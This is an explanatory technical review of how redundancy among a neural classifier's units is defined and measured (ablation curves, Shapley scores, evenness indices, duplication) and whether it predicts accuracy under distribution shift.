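# Redundancy among a neural classifier's internal units and its robustness under distribution shift

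## What does it mean for a classifier to spread a decision across its units?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Thousands of small components, called units, contribute to each label, and two networks with the same accuracy can spread a decision across their units very differently. Researchers call a network redundant when many units contribute in overlapping ways, so that losing a few of them changes little. Since 2018, several groups have studied whether redundant networks also perform well on pictures unlike the training pictures. They ran most of their experiments between 2018 and 2023, on networks that are small by 2026 standards.

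### From picture to label

Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat and truck. In a small network for this task, the early layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position. In a fully connected layer, which usually comes later, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. A "unit" is one neuron in a fully connected layer or one feature map in a convolutional layer, and its activation is its output for a given picture. However, in *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) counted every position in a feature map as a separate unit when they removed units, and the whole map as one unit when they compared activities.

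The last step is the readout, which computes a label from the penultimate layer, the one just before the output. Suppose this layer has 512 units. For each class, the network multiplies each of the 512 activations by a weight and adds up the results, then chooses the class with the highest total. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the penultimate layer because the final decision is a linear function of it.

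The readout is a sum, so a decision is spread across units when many of them each contribute a small part of the margin. Suppose the cat total beats the dog total by 4 for a picture of a cat. In one network, a single unit contributes 5 to that margin and the other 511 together subtract 1, so setting that unit to zero flips the label to dog. In another network, 100 units contribute 0.04 each, and any one of them can be set to zero without changing the label. Both networks give the same answer by the same margin, so the difference is visible only in the contributions of individual units.

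Ablation means fixing a unit's activation, usually at zero, in a trained network to see what changes. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) borrowed this approach from neuroscientists' studies of brain damage, deleting neurons one at a time and then in increasingly large groups. Pruning removes weights or units permanently, usually to make a network smaller. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, so the rest must produce the label without them.

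### Three properties under one name

The word redundancy covers three separate properties. Ablation tolerance is how much of a network's accuracy remains, or how many of its predicted labels stay the same, after units are removed. Duplication is the degree to which other units in the same layer can reproduce a unit's activity, just as any two of the price, tax and total on a receipt give the third. Evenness is how equally importance scores are distributed over the units.

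It is tempting to assume that duplicated units must be safe to remove. Casper and colleagues, who call removable units "prunable" and keep "redundant" for duplicated ones, proved by construction that this is wrong. A stripped-down version of their argument starts from a network whose last layer has one unit with activity u and readout weight 2, so that the output is 2u. Now widen the layer to two units without changing the output:

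- Add a copy of the unit and give it weight 0. The new unit is a duplicate, and removing it costs nothing.
- Add a unit with unrelated activity and give it weight 0. Removing it still costs nothing, but it duplicates nothing.
- Add a copy and set the two weights to 51 and −49. The output is still 2u and each unit perfectly duplicates the other, yet removing one of them sends the output to 51u or −49u.

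A classifier can spread a decision evenly across its units and still not tolerate ablation. In the same example, the weights of 51 and −49 are nearly equal in size, so a score based on weight size would rate the two units as almost equally important, yet the network breaks if either is removed. Tolerance also depends on how many units are removed together. If two identical units each add 3 to a margin and everything else subtracts a total of 2, the label survives the loss of either unit but flips if both are lost.

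These cases occur in trained networks as well as hand-built ones. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets, an early convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, varying only their width and the scale of their random starting weights. With one choice of starting weights, wider networks kept noticeably more of their labels under random ablation. With another, widening the networks raised this tolerance much less and made the units' activities far more correlated. Test accuracy did not fall with width in either case. A result about one of the three properties is therefore weak evidence about the other two, even in networks of the same design trained on the same images.

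### Kinds of distribution shift

Developers normally test a classifier on in-distribution data, pictures held back at random from the same source as the training set. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. The 2025 survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* separates covariate shifts, in which the inputs come from a changed domain, from semantic shifts, in which new classes appear. Training a network on sunny-day pictures and using it in the rain produces a covariate shift. Covariate shift is a broad category, and its benchmarks test quite different things.

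Some benchmarks test classifiers on corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses programs to apply 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. The corruptions are applied to test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the paper also introduces smaller versions called CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C. The corruptions change the pixels but not the object or its label. Researchers are supposed to leave them out of training, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it wasn't trained on.

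Other benchmarks test networks on newly collected, unmodified pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, returned to the image collection behind CIFAR-10 and gathered about 2,000 new pictures under the original labelling instructions. They also matched the mix of subtypes within each class, such as stealth bombers among the airplanes. Widely used networks still fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85% on the new set, now called CIFAR-10.1. ImageNet-R differs much more from the training data. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, assembled 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

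Robustness to artificial damage may not carry over to natural changes of this sort. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and often found little or no transfer from artificial to natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found a partial exception when they combined two methods of distorting the training images, which cut the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. But the distortion methods they tried helped little with shopfront photographs from a country absent from the training set. An internal measure that predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10-C would therefore need separate testing on ImageNet-R.

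Shortcut features cause a different kind of failure because they predict the label in the training data but not after the shift. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. The Waterbirds dataset creates the same problem with photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.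 A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

When the classes are new, the old readout has no output for them, so researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal features. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), for instance, the probe takes 512 features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and learns to sort CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes. Probe accuracy measures how well the features separate unfamiliar objects. A network that does well on this test may still do poorly when its original readout classifies altered pictures of familiar objects, and vice versa.

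Unlike all of these, adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker computes to fool one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a fixed size limit. Evidence about one kind of robustness therefore does not establish the other.

### Effective robustness

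Accuracy on the shifted test set is a misleading score for robustness because it favors networks that were more accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A scores 0.80 on the ordinary test and 0.75 under shift, while model B scores 0.90 and 0.76. Model B is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and model A's by only 5, so Taori and colleagues would call A more robust.

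The size of the drop is not a reliable measure of robustness either, because drops tend to shrink as networks improve. Across some 30 models, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on their new pictures was roughly 1.62 times the original accuracy minus 65.5, in percentage points. A network at 93% should therefore lose about eight points and a network at 97% about five, even if neither is unusually robust. A drop can also shrink when a network gets worse. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) reduced the ResNet-50's drop from 56.0 points to 43.5, but it raised the error on both tests, to 25.1% on ordinary pictures and 68.6% on renditions.

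Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the ordinary test and acc₂ its accuracy under shift. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard networks typically reach when their ordinary accuracy is x. To find it, one plots many standard networks, rescales both axes with the logit function ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the crowded region near 100%, and fits a straight line. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

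Recht and colleagues' figures give a rough example of effective robustness, with their simpler unscaled line as the baseline. One of their strongest networks scored 97.0% on the original test. The line predicts 91.6% on the new pictures and the network got 91.4%, so its effective robustness is about −0.2 points. The same design trained with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training picture, scored 97.1% on the original test and 93.0% on the new pictures, about 1.2 points above the line. Even that gain is uncertain, because there were only some 2,000 new pictures and the 95% confidence interval for the 93.0% runs from 91.8% to 94.0%.

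Redundancy research needs ordinary accuracy as a baseline, because it already predicts much of a model's accuracy under distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,060 models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, and a straight line on rescaled axes accounted for 99.5% of the variation. Any internal measure that rises with ordinary accuracy will therefore correlate with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for that reason alone. Ordinary accuracy leaves more to explain where the line fits badly, as it does for Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The extreme case is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

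Effective robustness is less reliable for comparing networks trained on different data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10.2, another remake of CIFAR-10. The models had an apparent advantage of 3.91 points when the baseline used CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.56 points when it also included ImageNet accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. This ratio would give models A and B scores of 0.94 and 0.84 without reference to any other network.

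### A forecast from familiar data

Computing effective robustness requires labelled pictures from after the shift, which a developer often lacks before deployment, so a number that needs only the trained network and familiar data is appealing. Chou and colleagues call such numbers markers and compare them to blood pressure or cholesterol, which doctors used to anticipate disease before they understood the mechanisms. In their experiments, networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes could differ markedly when probed on new ones, which is a reason to look beyond accuracy. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compute geometric scores from a network's features on CIFAR-10 and check them against accuracy on sets including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10-C. They intend their combined score for ranking saved versions from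 a single training run, not for predicting accuracy across unrelated models.

Ablation tolerance, duplication and evenness are all candidates for predicting robustness under shift, since each can be computed without shifted pictures. Shortcuts are the main reason for caution. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in the stars-and-moons task, rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all pass an in-distribution test, so accuracy on familiar pictures does not show which rule a network has learned. An internal measure uses more information than the network's output labels, but it is computed from the same familiar pictures. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared existing methods for predicting accuracy under shift and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups came from a strong spurious link between an attribute and the label. Five of the methods worked again on subgroups without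 such a link, with average rank correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance.

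## How is the spread measured?

Researchers measure ablation tolerance, evenness and duplication with separate procedures. Most of these procedures come from research on pruning, interpretability or ordinary test accuracy, and their details vary enough that two studies of "redundancy" may have measured quite different quantities.

### Ablation tolerance

A cumulative ablation curve tracks a network's accuracy as it loses more and more units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, produced such curves in four steps:

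1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Fix the first unit's activation at zero for every picture, leave all the weights alone, and measure accuracy.
3. Fix the next unit at zero as well, measure again, and continue until no working units remain.
4. Repeat with other random orders (they used ten) and average the curves.

The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. Morcos and colleagues used accuracy on the training pictures because they had trained some networks on shuffled labels, which can't be predicted for new pictures. They ablated units in every layer of a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they ablated only feature maps in the last three layers, so those curves apply only to the end of the network.

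The area under the accuracy curve summarizes the curve in one number. For example, a network might score 100%, 95%, 70%, 30% and 10% after losing none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its units. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.625, which is the average accuracy across all levels of removal. A network that scores 100%, 70%, 70%, 55% and 10% has the same area, although its accuracy falls by 30 points instead of five when it loses the first quarter of its units. Seeing the effect of removing a small share of units therefore requires the curve as well as the area.

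Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If a network with 90% accuracy loses some units, then gets a tenth of all pictures newly wrong and another tenth newly right, its accuracy is still 90%, but a fifth of its labels have changed. Casper and colleagues therefore estimated what proportion of the units they could ablate at random before 20% of the labels changed. This measure doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so a developer could also run it on unlabelled pictures. They used random sets because finding the largest removable set is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly for large networks.

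Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed weights instead of units. They defined a network's prunability as the smallest fraction α of its weights for which

L(α) ≤ (1 + β) × L(1).

Here L(α) is the training loss when the network keeps a fraction α of its weights, L(1) is the loss of the intact network, and β is the tolerance, which Kuhn and colleagues set at 0.1. The loss is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. If the intact network has a training loss of 0.200, the loss may therefore rise to 0.220 after pruning. If the network stays within that limit with 30% of its weights but not with fewer, its prunability is 0.30. A lower figure means more weights can be removed. By default, Kuhn and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero in a single pass, without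 retraining, but they also tried removing weights at random.

Prunability is at best an indirect guide to ablation tolerance. A unit can lose nine tenths of its incoming weights and still function, so a network with low prunability may still need every unit. The permitted rise in loss, set by β, is also relative to the network's original loss. If a loss of 0.2 can rise by 0.02, a loss of 0.002 can rise by only 0.0002. Kuhn and colleagues reported that the choice of β made little difference to how well prunability predicted accuracy on ordinary test data, but changing β does not make the limit absolute.

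### Importance scores

An evenness index needs an importance score for every unit. The simplest score is the drop in performance from ablating that unit alone, such as a fall in accuracy or a rise in loss. Computing it takes a separate run through the data for each unit, which is slow when a network has thousands of units.

Pruning methods often use a Taylor estimate, which takes less computation than ablating each unit. It uses the gradient ∂L/∂a, the rate at which the loss L changes with a unit's activation a, which standard software computes for all units at once. Ablation moves the activation from a to 0, so the estimated change in loss is −a × ∂L/∂a. For a unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, the estimate is a rise of 0.6. The estimate follows a straight line from the current activation to zero, but the true loss usually follows a curve. When a network is very confident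 in a correct label, the loss is almost flat nearby, so the estimate can be close to zero even for a unit whose removal would change the predicted label.

Both scores consider one unit at a time with all the others in place, so they miss interactions. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. A unit's score is the average difference it makes when it joins a set of other units:

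φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S work, n is the number of units, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets without unit i that are the same size as S, which gives every size equal weight. The scores add up to the performance of the whole network. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, and two interchangeable units get the same score.

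Suppose a network labels a picture correctly if either of two units works. Ablating one of them changes nothing, so single-unit ablation gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value of each is 0.5, the average of 1 when the unit is added to an empty network and 0 when it is added after the other unit. If the network instead needs both units, single-unit ablation gives each a score of 1, but the Shapley values are still 0.5. Neuron Shapley therefore gives credit to backup units that single-unit ablation misses, but its scores can be the same whether the network needs both units or only one.

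Calculating Shapley values exactly would require testing every possible set of units, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling. They removed the units one by one in a random order, recorded the drop in performance at each removal, and averaged each unit's drops over many such orders. The cumulative ablation curve uses the same procedure, apart from the choice of replacement value, but averages performance at each number of units removed.

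Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters (feature maps, in effect) of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. A random draw of 20 includes any of the top 20 only about 2% of the time, so a random ablation curve can look flat at first even when a network depends heavily on a few units.

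Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found a similar imbalance in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 large sub-networks called experts. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 14%. Removing a single high-scoring expert lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Experts are much bigger than units, but the result suggests that the order of removal also matters in larger, newer systems.

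### Evenness

To compare scores s₁, s₂ and so on, one first converts them into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = |sᵢ| / Σ|sⱼ|.

Using absolute values is convenient but debatable, because some units reduce accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou raised a face classifier's average accuracy on a demographically balanced test set from 84.9% to 91.7% by removing the filters with the most negative scores. An index based on absolute values counts such filters as important.

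Three standard formulas summarise the shares:

- Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Its exponential, e^H, gives an effective number of units.
- The participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², also gives an effective number of units, but it puts more weight on the largest shares.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is G = ΣΣ|pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n, summed over all ordered pairs of units. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one unit out of many has everything.

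If four units have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. The entropy is 0.94, and its exponential is 2.56. For the Gini coefficient, six ordered pairs differ by 0.6 and the other pairs have no difference, which gives 3.6/8, or 0.45.

| Importance shares | Participation ratio | Exponential of entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
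| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 96 units with 0 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 0.98 |

In the last row, adding 96 useless units leaves both effective numbers unchanged but raises the Gini coefficient almost to its maximum. This happens because the effective numbers measure how many units contribute, while the Gini coefficient measures how unequal the contributions are across all the units in the layer.

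Dixit and colleagues have published an index of this kind, the Index of Distributed Computation. It squares each unit's Shapley score, converts the squares into shares and rescales their entropy to run from 0 to 1. In the four-unit example, dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln 4, gives 0.68 for the original shares but only 0.20 for shares computed from their squares.

They tested the index on small MNIST networks trained with and without L1 or L2 regularisation, penalties that push weights towards zero. Networks without a penalty had more even scores. In networks with 200 hidden units, removing the 40 most important reduced accuracy to about 50% without a penalty and to chance with a penalty. Removing the other 160 slightly reduced accuracy without a penalty and had no effect with one. The more even network therefore tolerated the loss of its most important units better, but it had fewer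 units that could be removed without reducing accuracy. How these networks rank by ablation tolerance depends on which units are removed first.

Dixit and colleagues designed their index to describe how a network distributes its work, and the MNIST experiments used ordinary digits. The closest studies of robustness measure the spread of other quantities. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) divides importance among frequency bands of the input picture, from coarse shapes to fine detail. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) examines individual units, but measures how sensitive each one is to adversarial attack. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) uses a measure based on the Gini coefficient to summarise how a network responds to transformations of increasing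 strength.

Schoots and Cope (2023), in *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, come closer to a test under shift. They removed low-entropy bits from the internal code of a network trained without labels, which could notably improve its performance on three shifted datasets. But a bit's entropy measures how much it varies from one input to the next, not how evenly the bits share importance. It is therefore reasonable to try an evenness index for units as a predictor of accuracy under shift, but premature to treat it as an established one.

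### Duplication

The simplest test for duplication is the correlation between two units' activations over a set of pictures. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that either unit's activation can be computed from the other's by rescaling it and adding a constant. Casper and colleagues plotted the absolute correlations between units in the final convolutional layer. But pairwise correlations can miss duplication that involves several units. If one unit's activation is the sum of the activations of ten independent units with equal variance, it can be computed exactly from those ten, but its correlation with each is only 0.32.

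A rank count detects such cases. In a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, the rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The remaining units are duplicates. Real activations almost never match a weighted sum exactly, so Casper and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, or components, in which activations vary most and orders them by variance. They counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. If a layer has 512 units and 60 components are enough, 452 units count as duplicated.

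A related measure is the participation ratio of the variances λᵢ along the PCA directions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². It is commonly used to calculate effective dimension, the number of directions that a network's representations substantially use. Both measures use variance as a stand-in for relevance. A direction with little variance can still decide a label if the readout gives it a large weight, so the 5% of variance that a PCA count ignores may matter.

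A duplicated unit is also expendable only if someone repairs the network after removing it. Casper and colleagues describe how to repair a whole layer by keeping a smaller set of units and recalculating their outgoing weights so that the next layer receives nearly the same input as before. Ablation does not include this repair, so a layer full of duplicates can still fail an ablation test.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested whether the useful information in a layer is available from almost any part of it. They chose random subsets of the units in the penultimate layer and trained a new linear probe on each subset. Their measure is

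DR = 1 − f/n,

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest subset size at which the probes reach, on average, a fraction δ of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer. They averaged over five random subsets of each size, and tried only a few sizes, so the values are coarse. With δ = 0.9, some of the networks they trained on ImageNet gave these results:

| Network and size of penultimate layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
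|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16, 384 units | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, 2,048 units | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16, 4,096 units | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A ResNet-50 could do without a random 90% of its units when classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 20% when distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, so a network's degree of diffused redundancy depends on the task. The tolerance for lost accuracy is also generous, since a probe on a subset of units needs to score only 81% if a probe on the full layer scores 90%.

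Random subsets work partly because they capture much of what the top PCA components capture. For the ResNet-50, a probe on a random subset of more than about 20% of the units did nearly as well as a probe on the same number of top PCA components. The effect also depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of the network with narrower penultimate layers, diffused redundancy shrank, and a version with eight units needed around 90% of them.

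Because each subset gets a fresh probe, the test shows whether the remaining units contain enough information to build a good classifier, but not whether the original readout would work without the missing units. Average accuracy also doesn't show how the loss is spread across classes. In a ten-class task, a fall from 90% to 81% could mean that every class lost nine points or that one class failed completely. Nanda and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient over the classes' accuracies and found that it rose as they dropped units in every network and dataset they compared, with a few classes suffering most of the loss. A subset can therefore meet a tolerance based on average accuracy and still be nearly useless for some classes.

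### Class selectivity

Class selectivity approaches the spread of information from the opposite side, by checking how far each unit specialises in one class. Morcos and colleagues calculate a unit's average activation for each class and define

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. For a feature map, they first average over positions. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 when a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 when it responds to only one. It stays in that range because these networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero.

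In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use the index as an inverse measure of how widely class information is distributed across units. They reason that an accurate network must represent the classes somewhere, so if individual units are unselective, the information must be spread across many of them. They average the index within each layer before averaging across layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, don't dominate the result. They leave out the output layer, whose units are selective by design.

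Low selectivity does not always mean that information is spread across units. A unit that never activates scores 0 but carries no information. A unit can also be informative about many classes without favouring one. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, selectivity fell but the mutual information between individual feature maps and the class labels rose.

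Selectivity does not measure a unit's importance either. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. An evenness index based on selectivity would describe what units respond to, but it could badly misrepresent how much the network depends on them.

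### How the properties come apart

The one-unit examples that distinguish ablation tolerance from duplication extend to layers of any size. Casper and colleagues double the width of a layer with activations u and readout weights θ without changing its output. If the new activations are [u, v], with the units in v unrelated to u and to one another, and the weights are [θ, 0], the layer gains units that can be removed without affecting the output, but no duplicates. If the activations are [u, u] and the weights are ½[θ + b, θ − b], the layer gains duplicates, but removing them changes the output more as the constant b grows. Setting θ to 2 and b to 100 gives the earlier weights of 51 and −49.

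Random ablation would only partly reveal the spare half of the [u, v] layer. Removing 30% of the layer's units at random removes about 30% of the half that matters, so a curve plotted against the fraction removed looks much like the narrow network's curve, although the number of units that can be removed is twice as large.

In trained networks, the number of removable units can also grow faster than the number of duplicated units. When Casper and colleagues widened ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 networks for ImageNet, the number of units that random ablation could remove grew much faster than network size, while the number of duplicated units grew at roughly the same rate as network size.

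Evenness also doesn't reliably indicate ablation tolerance. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" when the evidence reaches 0.95, and ten units contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 1.0. The participation ratio is 10 and the Gini coefficient is 0, so the decision is perfectly even, but losing any unit lowers the total to 0.9 and changes the label. Now suppose one unit contributes 0.96 and the other nine share the remaining 0.04. The participation ratio falls to 1.08, but the network can lose any or all of the nine small units and still output "cat".

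The even network's total is too close to the threshold to withstand losses. If the threshold were 0.55, it could lose any four of its ten units without changing its decision, while the uneven network would still fail whenever it lost its large unit. An even spread makes the effect of losing units predictable, but it protects a decision only when the total exceeds the threshold by more than the lost units contributed.

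### What can distort a measurement

The value that replaces a removed unit's activation affects the result, so curves from studies that use different replacement values are not directly comparable. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues compared setting a feature map to zero with setting it to its average activation. Averages did significantly more damage, so they used zero throughout. Ghorbani and Zou used averages, reasoning that zeros disturb the typical strength of the signal that reaches the next layer. One plausible reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that many ReLU units output zero for most images. If a unit is at 0 for nine images in ten and at 10 for the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never takes.

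Evenness also depends on treating individual units as the natural parts of a layer. Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 1 and 0 and readout weights of 1 and 0, so the first unit contributes the entire output. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives activations of about 0.71 and 0.71 and weights of about 0.71 and 0.71. The output is still 1, but each unit now contributes half, and the participation ratio rises from 1 to 2. A PCA count would not change, because rotation preserves the variances along the principal directions.

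Morcos and colleagues dealt with this by also adding random noise to all units at once, which disturbs the layer in random directions instead of along one unit at a time. Networks trained on shuffled labels were more sensitive than the others to both treatments, so this comparison didn't depend on the choice of units. Units are probably not an arbitrary way to divide up a layer, though, because Nanda and colleagues found that probes on randomly chosen units did significantly better than probes on the same number of random mixtures of all the units.

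Backups can hide a unit's importance, as when either of two units is enough. This is a practical concern with dropout training, because a network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies. When Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks on random labels with dropout rates of 10% to 30%, accuracy held until they had removed roughly the same fraction of units, then fell quickly. An ablation test that stops at the dropout rate would miss the fall. Ghorbani and Zou likewise found that a face classifier trained with dropout was more robust to losing its most important filters, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

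Comparisons between wide and narrow networks depend on whether one reports a count or a fraction. Kuhn and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 networks of various widths and found that wider ones kept more weights in total but a smaller fraction of them. They chose the fraction because wider networks also did better on test data. For diffused redundancy, the choice can reverse how networks compare. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 needs 5% of its 4,096 units and the ResNet-50 needs 10% of its 2,048, which is about 205 units in both cases. ViT S-16 looks the least redundant of the three by fraction but needs the fewest units, about 115.

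Casper and colleagues instead measured the factor by which the number of removable or duplicated units grew each time the network's width doubled. They showed that the expected factor is 2 in an untrained network with random weights, so only growth above that can reflect something the network learned in training.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Suppose units A and C both respond to cats, and unit B in the next layer passes on C's signal only when A is inactive. In the intact network, A provides all the evidence for "cat" and B provides none. When A is ablated, B switches on and restores the label, so A's importance score is zero. A zero score can also occur because later layers discard a unit's activity, as Casper and colleagues mention. Ablating A and B together would distinguish the two cases. This ambiguity does not arise in the penultimate layer, because only the readout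 follows and a unit's contribution to each class total is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

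## Do the measures predict accuracy on ordinary test data?

Among small networks trained on CIFAR-10, ablation curves and prunability both predict accuracy on ordinary test images far better than chance, but the reason is less clear. A choice the developer makes before training, such as the dropout rate, can change both a network's redundancy and its test accuracy without either affecting the other. The experiments with the highest correlations do little to rule this out.

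### Ablation curves

Morcos and colleagues expected networks that memorise their training pictures to tolerate ablation (the removal of units) poorly. A network that finds a pattern can label many pictures with one rule, but a network that memorises has to store something about each picture, which should take up more of its units. Removing a random unit is then more likely to destroy information the network uses.

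To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the training labels for a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy sooner under ablation than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster fall. This supports the reasoning about memorisation but is weak evidence about networks people would actually use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that conclusions from random labels may not carry over to typical training, because shuffling artificially changes the dataset.

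A more realistic experiment used 200 networks of a single design, all trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels. They differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalised best kept their accuracy longer under ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, a smaller area under the curve went with a larger generalisation error, but the networks fell into separate clusters. Morcos and colleagues also saw the relationship within clusters, and thought training might converge on a few distinct kinds of solution.

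They then tested whether the area could help a developer choose training settings without a separate test set. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures used in each training step). The rank correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914. When they repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area, the results were as follows:

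| The chosen setting was | Using the ablation curve | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| the best of the 48 | 13% of the time | 2% |
| among the best five | 83% | 10% |
| among the best ten | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network was about one percentage point less accurate than the best available. The area was therefore useful for avoiding bad settings but poor for finding the best one. Morcos and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler predictor such as training loss, which alone might have identified the combinations of learning rate and batch size that train badly.

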